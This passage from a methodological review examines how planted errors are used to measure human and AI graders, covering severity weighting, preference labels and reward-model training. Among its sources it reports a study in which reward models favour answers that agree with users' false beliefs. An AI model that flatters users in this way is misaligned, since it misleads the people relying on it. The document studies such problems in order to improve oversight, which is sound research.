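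The difference depends largely on what a rubric's writer can foresee. A doctor writing criteria for a question about chest pain will probably include one about seeking urgent care, but can't list every number that an answer might get wrong. For example, a criterion for a wrong blood-pressure target has to name the correct target, and the doctor may not expect the answer to mention one.

HealthBench questions with more rubric criteria had fewer unchanged scores after an error was planted, but the extra criteria did not reliably lower the altered answer's score. Scores on criteria unrelated to the error distinguished the two versions no better than chance.

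Other automatic checks have similar gaps. In Ghafouri's study, the benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. The rule-based checker caught all 38 but none of the 60 wrong codes. Together, the checker and a majority vote of the AI judges caught 97% of all faults, because they missed different ones.

### When the grader knows what to look for

Adding a criterion for an error shows whether the grader missed it only because the rubric lacked one. *When Rubrics Fail* turned its 13 error descriptions into criteria and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. The criterion for needless emergency referral caught 86% of those errors, and the one for wrong treatment caught 62%. The grader still missed most wrong doses and thresholds, with detection rising to only 31% and 17%. The criteria for these errors didn't give the correct number, so the grader still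 had to know it.

The grader caught 91% of the invented evidence and flagged only about 1% of the original answers. But when the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader still called 29 of them fabricated. It did the same for 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. The criterion apparently led the grader to flag citations whether or not they were real, though the original answers seldom triggered this.

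Supplying the facts in the rubric works better. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, the researchers compared a general rubric with specific ones whose writers had access to the source material. On the hardest pairs, a small grader, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.40 with the general rubric and 0.74 with the specific ones, where 0.5 is chance. With a specific rubric, the grader mostly has to check the answer against the supplied facts, so it needs less medical knowledge of its own.

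Web searches can supply facts that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but the first results are mixed. GPT-4.1 searched for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs of answers with tied scores. It flagged the planted error as unsupported in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged the original text in 55%. Nobody had verified the original claims, so some of those it flagged may have been wrong.

### Measuring the size of the penalty

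Few studies measure whether a grader deducts more points for a worse error. Fox et al. and Zubeldia et al. compared how often graders reacted to errors of different severity, but not how many points they deducted.

A direct test would plant errors at several levels of severity and compare the average drop in score at each level. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) describes such a test for an AI judge of drone images. The researchers degrade the images in steps and calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the severity level and the average drop in the judge's score. The correlation is 1 if every step up in severity brings a larger drop.

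The rank correlation ignores the size of the drops, which can matter more than their order. Suppose two graders score answers out of 100 and lose these points on average at each level:

| Grader | Cosmetic | Local | Answer-changing | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| U | 5 | 4 | 40 | 0.5 |

Grader T ranks the levels perfectly but barely penalises a wrong answer. Grader U swaps the two mildest levels but is far more useful to anyone who wants wrong answers to score badly. Harmless edits provide the baseline for these numbers. If grader T also takes off 0.3 points when an answer is merely reworded, then it penalises a wrong total no more than a change of phrasing.

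## Why does the verdict on a rater depend on which errors were planted?

A rater's overall detection rate is an average over the errors that researchers chose to plant. If those errors come from several levels of severity, then:

overall detection = sum over levels of (share of errors at that level) × (detection rate at that level)

The researchers choose the shares, which make up the severity mix. Only the detection rates depend on the rater. Suppose two raters have these rates:

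| Level | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 30% | 70% |
| Local | 50% | 50% |
| Answer-changing | 80% | 40% |

Rater 1 reads like an accountant and Rater 2 like a proofreader. One research team plants mostly cosmetic errors and another plants mostly answer-changing ones:

| Mix (cosmetic/local/answer-changing) | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 41% | 0.42 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 61% |
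| 10/20/70 | 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.56 = 69% | 0.07 + 0.10 + 0.28 = 45% |

Each team would report a clear winner, and they would name different raters. Subtracting one rater's total from the other's shows why:

Rater 1's lead = 0.4 × (share of answer-changing errors − share of cosmetic errors)

Local errors don't affect the comparison because both raters catch half of them, so Rater 1 leads whenever a team plants more answer-changing errors than cosmetic ones. Changing the mix can reverse the ranking only if each rater is better than the other at some level, because a rater who is at least as good at every level can't fall behind.

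### Reversals among real reviewers

In the largest test of graded errors in scientific papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found little sign of such a reversal. Their twelve AI reviewers ranked in essentially the same order at every severity level, so a different mix of severities would hardly have changed the ranking. However, the levels run from subtle to blatant, and a reviewer who can spot subtle mistakes can usually spot blatant ones too. Levels based on consequence might separate the reviewers differently. In the *BMJ* trial of peer reviewers, adding minor errors to the score also did not change the comparison between trained and untrained reviewers.

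The type of error did change the order. With the same detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run programs, caught almost equal shares of the errors in astrophysics papers:

| Error type | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18.2% | 26.7% |
| Numbers | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 71.4% |
| General argument | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| All errors | 61.3% | 61.0% |

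The four types were about equally common. If 70% of the errors had been in the numbers and 10% in each of the other types, Claude Code would have led by 79% to 72%. With 70% in the general argument, GPT-5.5 would have led by 68% to 58%. These figures are rough, because each rate is based on about 45 errors and has a 95% interval of about 8 to 16 points either way.

Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades. A medical test's detection rate, called its sensitivity, is the share of people with a disease whom the test flags. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein first described in 1978 how this rate can vary between groups of patients, for example with the severity of their disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*,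 warn that a test developed among high-risk people will typically have a lower sensitivity among low-risk people. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* draws the conclusion in its title from a study of tests for a stomach bacterium.

The choice of cases can make a test look better than it is. Researchers often evaluate tuberculosis tests on people who have come to a clinic with symptoms. These patients tend to carry more bacteria, which makes the disease easier to detect. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* warns that sensitivity might fall substantially when health workers screen a whole community. A set of bugs that human reviewers have already caught, like one of the two sets in the CriticGPT study, could similarly make human reviewers look better than they are.

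### Giving the misses different weights

Instead of counting misses, a researcher can add up how much they matter:

missed penalty per error = sum over levels of (share of errors) × (1 − detection rate) × (weight)

Take weights of 0.1 for a cosmetic error, 1 for a local error and 5 for an answer-changing one, borrowed from the translation scale of Freitag and colleagues. In the mix with 60% cosmetic errors, the penalties are:

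- Rater 1: (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 5) = 0.292
- Rater 2: (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.5 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.6 × 5) = 0.468

Rater 1 now comes out ahead on the same errors that gave Rater 2 a lead of 20 points. Other weights give other results:

| Weights (cosmetic, local, answer-changing) | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.59 | 0.39 | Rater 2 |
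| 1, 1, 5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | Rater 2 |
| 1, 1, 10 | 0.77 | 0.93 | Rater 1 |
| 0.1, 1, 5 | 0.29 | 0.47 | Rater 1 |
| 0.1, 1, 25 | 0.69 | 1.67 | Rater 1 |

Cosmetic errors are six times as common as answer-changing ones in this mix, so Rater 1 has the lower penalty only if an answer-changing error is more than six times as bad as a cosmetic one. In the mix with 70% answer-changing errors, it only has to be more than one-seventh as bad, so Rater 1 has the lower penalty under any sensible weights.

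Researchers who compare raters could test a range of weights, as Freitag and colleagues did for translation systems. Publishing the break-even ratio would be better still, because readers could then decide for themselves whether a wrong total is more than six times as bad as a misspelling.

### Noticing an error, deciding wrongly and paying for it

A detection rate measures only whether a rater notices errors. The consequences of a missed error can depend on circumstances. If the total for an order of boxes is $2 too high, the customer's budget can determine whether the error leads to a wrong decision, and the loss from that decision depends on how badly the customer needed the boxes.

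The teachers who checked an AI judge's scores for Dong and colleagues missed more than half of the false ones. But they had already scored the same videos themselves, and they changed their own score in only 21% of cases after seeing a false one. Scoring first probably protected them, since a teacher who saw the AI's score first would have had no judgement of their own to keep.

Noticing can also fail to produce the right decision, as when judges in Ghafouri's study passed runs whose contradictions they had pointed out.

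Expected loss combines how often things go wrong with what they cost, including the cost of false alarms. If each faulty output contains one error:

expected loss per output = p × (missed penalty) + (1 − p) × f × c

Here p is the share of outputs with an error, f is the rater's false-alarm rate and c is the cost of a false alarm, in the same units as the weights. Suppose 5% of outputs contain an error and a false alarm costs 0.5 points. Rater 1 flags 10% of clean outputs and Rater 2 flags 2%. With the penalties of 0.292 and 0.468, the expected losses are:

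- Rater 1: (0.05 × 0.292) + (0.95 × 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.062
- Rater 2: (0.05 × 0.468) + (0.95 × 0.02 × 0.5) = 0.033

Rater 2 now has the lower total loss despite missing more of what matters, because clean outputs are so common that false alarms account for most of Rater 1's loss. Ghafouri's results show that false alarms can outnumber real warnings when faults are rare. If 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would point to a real fault, compared with 63% if 5% of runs were faulty.

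How much checking is worthwhile also depends on how serious a missed error would be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts of figures from company accounts. Looking up one line took 3 minutes, and each error that escaped meant 10 hours lost. With nine lookups, which took 27 minutes, the reviewer caught every planted error. If a share q of drafts contains an error, full checking prevents an average loss of 600 × q minutes per draft, so it is worthwhile when q is above 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%. If an escaped error meant only half an hour lost, as a cosmetic one might, full checking would be worthwhile only when more than 90% of drafts contained an error. A reviewer who skips most lines could therefore be careless when errors are serious but sensible when they are cosmetic.

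### When does a missed error change a preference label?

Companies often train models using preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to the same question a rater picked as better. A program called a reward model learns from many of these labels to score answers, and it supplies the scores used in training.

A rater may miss an error and still give the same label. Suppose only one of the two answers contains an error. Let g be its lead over the other answer on everything except the error, and let w be the number of points the rater should deduct for the error. If g is negative, the flawed answer loses whether or not the rater notices the error. If g is larger than w, the flawed answer should win even after the deduction. Missing the error changes the label only when g is between 0 and w.

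For example, one answer about the boxes gives the wrong total but gains a 2-point lead over the other answer by being clearer and friendlier. The wrong total should lower its score by 5 points, so a rater who misses the error picks the worse answer. If the error were a misspelling worth 0.1 points, the clearer answer would still be better, and a rater who missed the misspelling would still choose correctly.

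How often this happens depends on how far apart the answers are. If g is equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10, a missed error changes the label with probability w ÷ 20. If g runs only from −1 to 1, the answers are closely matched and small errors matter more:

| Missed error | Weight | Labels changed, wide gaps | Labels changed, narrow gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% |
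| Local | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| Answer-changing | 5 | 25% | 50% |

With wide gaps, dividing the missed penalty by 20 gives the share of labels that a rater gets wrong, which is 1.5% for Rater 1 and 2.3% for Rater 2 in the mostly cosmetic mix. With narrow gaps, a local error damages the labels as much as an answer-changing one, because either is enough to decide the comparison. Two answers from the same model may well be closely matched, so a study that left out local errors could miss much of the damage to its labels.

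If both answers contain the same error, missing it does not change which answer the rater prefers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical study of models that agree with users' false beliefs, makes the same point about reward models. They can learn to favor or avoid a flaw only from "mixed pairs", in which one answer has the flaw and the other does not.

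This calculation assumes that raters give the errors they notice the right weight, but they may not. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid workers mark errors in AI answers and another group score the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Because different people did the two tasks, the scorers may have underweighted the factual errors or missed them. Either way, a factual error that lowers the overall score only slightly will rarely decide a preference label.

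### From wrong labels to a worse model

Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error in their labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports 80% accuracy on a standard test when a quarter of the training ratings were randomised, and 76% when half were. Accuracy fell to about chance only when every rating was random. Shifting the ratings systematically made almost no difference, presumably because a rater who is equally generous to both answers still prefers the same one.

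A reward model can be damaged with little loss of accuracy, however. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed a share of the labels in a public dataset of human preferences and trained two small reward models on it. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. With half the labels reversed, the top-scoring answer among up to 64 candidates was no better than one picked at random, although its score kept rising as candidates were added.

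It also mattered which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left the signal largely intact, while reversing the 30% closest to a tie nearly destroyed it. Cosmetic errors change labels only in near-ties, but this result doesn't show that overlooking them does similar damage. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a rater who overlooks a misspelling in a near-tie chooses almost at random, so that rater's labels don't consistently favor the worse output.

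Errors that push many labels in the same direction are more worrying. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous questions, so wrong labels are not spread evenly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concludes from earlier research that flaws in a training signal can survive learning and grow stronger through optimisation.

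Shapira and colleagues show how the growth works. In their model of training, the probability of each answer is multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have some flaw, and the flaw changes an answer's reward by δ. The odds of a flawed answer are then multiplied by e^(βδ). With β = 10:

| How raters treat the flaw | δ | Flawed answers after training |
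|---|---|---|
| They penalise it | −0.2 | 1.5% |
| They ignore it | 0 | 10% |
| They slightly prefer answers with it | 0.2 | 45% |

In this model, a flaw that raters merely miss neither spreads nor goes away. It spreads if it comes with something raters like. Hosking and colleagues found one way this could happen. The workers overlooked more factual errors in answers that sounded assertive, and they also tended to score those answers higher.

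Shapira and colleagues checked their theory against public reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of questions in which a user stated a false belief, agreeing with the user earned a higher average reward than correcting the mistake. When they picked the top-scoring answer from more candidates, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Agreeing with a false belief is a serious flaw, so this experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that trivial flaws spread the same way.

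A wrong reward can also be harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which answers gain probability during training. In the simplest case:

growth of an answer's score within the model = (its probability) × (its reward − the current average reward)

Suppose the average reward is 0.4 and an answer with a wrong total should get 0. If a rater misses the error and gives the answer 0.3, the reward is still below average and training makes the answer rarer. If the rater gives it 0.6, training makes the answer more common. A miss has little effect if the model almost never gives that answer.

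Some wrong rewards even help training. A model can get stuck on a mediocre answer that it produces more often than the best one, so marking the mediocre answer too harshly can speed up learning. Version 4 of the answer about the boxes, which has a wrong step but the correct total, could be such an answer. A rater who marks it more harshly than the customer's interests require might still help the training.

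The mathematics covers a simplified model that answers a single question, but Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure for reward models to account for how harmful each wrong ranking would be. The adjusted measures usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. How much an error harms training therefore depends on the model as well as the error, so a severity label fixed in advance can't fully capture it.

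### Should trivial errors count?

One reason to plant only consequential errors is that raters have limited attention. A rater who spends a minute on a misspelling has less time to check a total. Raters may also have been told not to nitpick, as in the study by McAleese and colleagues. A low detection rate for cosmetic errors would then partly measure how well they followed instructions.

A large number of trivial errors could also change what raters look for. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people searching a cluttered display found rare targets more quickly and accurately when different targets earned different rewards. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. If the same holds for reading, raters in a test where 60% of the errors are cosmetic may start looking for misspellings even when their instructions say that totals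 matter more.

Defenders of trivial errors reply that missing them reveals inattention. The study by Zubeldia and colleagues offers some support, since the AI reviewers that caught more of the subtle errors also caught more of the blatant ones. But a rater can pass an easy test of attention and still fail to check facts. Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different question, and workers rated them below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. Workers doing similar tasks still reported too few factual errors. The inference would fail altogether for Raters 1 and 2, since the one who misses more misspellings is the better judge of totals. Researchers using trivial errors to measure attention should first check that raters who catch them also catch more serious ones.

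Small errors can also add up, though with the weights used here this is truer of local errors than of cosmetic ones. For every 100 errors in the mostly cosmetic mix, Rater 1 misses:

- 42 cosmetic errors, worth 4.2 points
- 15 local errors, worth 15 points
- 2 answer-changing errors, worth 10 points

Counting only errors that change the answer would ignore about two-thirds of that penalty. Most of the ignored part would come from false statements that happen not to affect the answer.

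Another reply concerns raters that are AI models. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT mostly on code with planted bugs, and found that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A grader trained only on consequential errors would probably stop reporting other errors. That would be welcome if those were nitpicks, but harmful if they included false statements that another reader might rely on.

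The arguments for leaving errors out are therefore much stronger for cosmetic errors than for local ones. If raters have instructions to ignore cosmetic flaws, it is reasonable to keep those flaws out of the main score and plant only enough to report a separate rate. Local errors belong in the main test because they are wrong, they can decide close comparisons, and whether they matter depends on a reader the rater may never meet.

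### Designing the test

Researchers can prevent much of the confusion by planting errors at every combination of severity and subtlety. Three levels of severity and two of subtlety make a grid of six cells. With 40 errors per cell, or 240 in total, a detection rate of 50% in one cell has a 95% interval of about 15 points either way. Zubeldia and colleagues built a similar grid with at most 15 errors per cell in each field, so the detection rate for a single cell in one field is very uncertain.

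Errors in the same paper are not fully independent, because some papers are harder to check than others. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random rather than individual errors. They also tested whether a blatant error distracts reviewers from a subtle one in the same copy. Detection did not depend measurably on how severe the neighbouring errors were, but testing whether their presence matters at all would require copies with only one error each.

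Researchers also need to test raters on outputs without planted errors, both unedited and harmlessly reworded. If Rater 2 objected to 65% of these, its 70% detection rate for cosmetic errors would be little evidence that it can recognize them.

Researchers should also finalize the severity labels before anyone rates the outputs. Suppose Rater 1 misses 14 of 70 answer-changing errors, and the researchers then review the misses and relabel five of them as local. The detection rate for answer-changing errors rises from 56 ÷ 70 = 80% to 56 ÷ 65 = 86%, although the rater has caught no more errors. Each relabelling might be defensible, but nobody would have reconsidered those errors if the rater had caught them. Researchers should finalize the weights in advance too, since a small change in them can reverse a ranking.

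### Reweighting to the natural mix

Planted errors seldom come in the same proportions as errors in ordinary outputs. If researchers know the natural mix of severity levels, they can estimate a rater's detection rate on ordinary outputs by weighting each planted error. The weight is the share of natural errors at that severity level divided by the share of planted errors at the same level.

Suppose a study plants 10 cosmetic, 20 local and 70 answer-changing errors, and the natural mix is 60/30/10. Rater 1's results become:

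| Level | Caught | Weight per error | Weighted catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 3 of 10 | 60 ÷ 10 = 6 | 18 |
| Local | 10 of 20 | 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5 | 15 |
| Answer-changing | 56 of 70 | 10 ÷ 70 = 0.14 | 8 |
| Total | 69 of 100 | | 41 of 100 |

Reweighting lowers the rate from 69% to 41%, which is what Rater 1 scored when the researchers planted the natural mix directly. But the new figure is much less certain because it rests mainly on ten cosmetic errors, and each one the rater catches or misses moves the total by six points. The 95% interval widens from about 8 points either way to about 18. Planting roughly equal numbers of errors at each level would have narrowed it to about 11, so researchers who intend to reweight should plant enough errors at every common level.

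Reweighting also requires knowing the natural mix of errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives a rare estimate for published AI papers. An AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. The researchers judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes (33%) to be more substantive. The checker gave 76 that label, and the researchers agreed on 62 of those.

Even this estimate doesn't show whether Rater 1 or Rater 2 does better. If we count the 33% as answer-changing, the result depends on how the other 67% divide between cosmetic and local errors. Rater 2 leads by 60% to 46% if they are all cosmetic, while Rater 1 leads by 60% to 47% if they are all local. With an even split, the two raters are nearly tied.

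The 263 mistakes also include only those the checker found. In a separate test, it caught 60% of 90 planted mistakes, with a rate of 67% for formulas but only 54% for cross-references. If it found 30 real mistakes of each kind, dividing by these rates would put the true numbers at about 45 and 56. This correction works only if planted mistakes are as hard to find as real ones, and it cannot recover a kind of mistake that the checker never catches.

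Reweighting likewise can't show how well a rater detects kinds of errors that the researchers didn't plant. If they planted no cosmetic errors, they have no cosmetic detection rate to reweight. They also can't learn how the rater does on obvious answer-changing errors if all the ones they planted were subtle. They would need to reweight by subtlety as well as severity, which requires planted errors for every combination of the two.

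Reweighting also cannot correct for a rater who behaves differently when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect is hard to reduce and occurs even among trained radiologists and airport security staff. A rater who detects 80% of errors in a test where most outputs contain one may therefore detect a smaller share in daily work where only one output in a hundred does.

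Testing raters at the natural error frequency avoids this problem but takes many outputs. At a frequency of 1%, collecting 50 errors takes 5,000 outputs. Researchers can reduce the extra work by planting errors in a rater's ordinary work. An AI grader that judges each output separately cannot learn from experience that errors are rare, but it may respond to information about them in its instructions. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* looked up more lines when the stated error rate was higher. Researchers should therefore give an AI grader the same information in the test as it will have in use.
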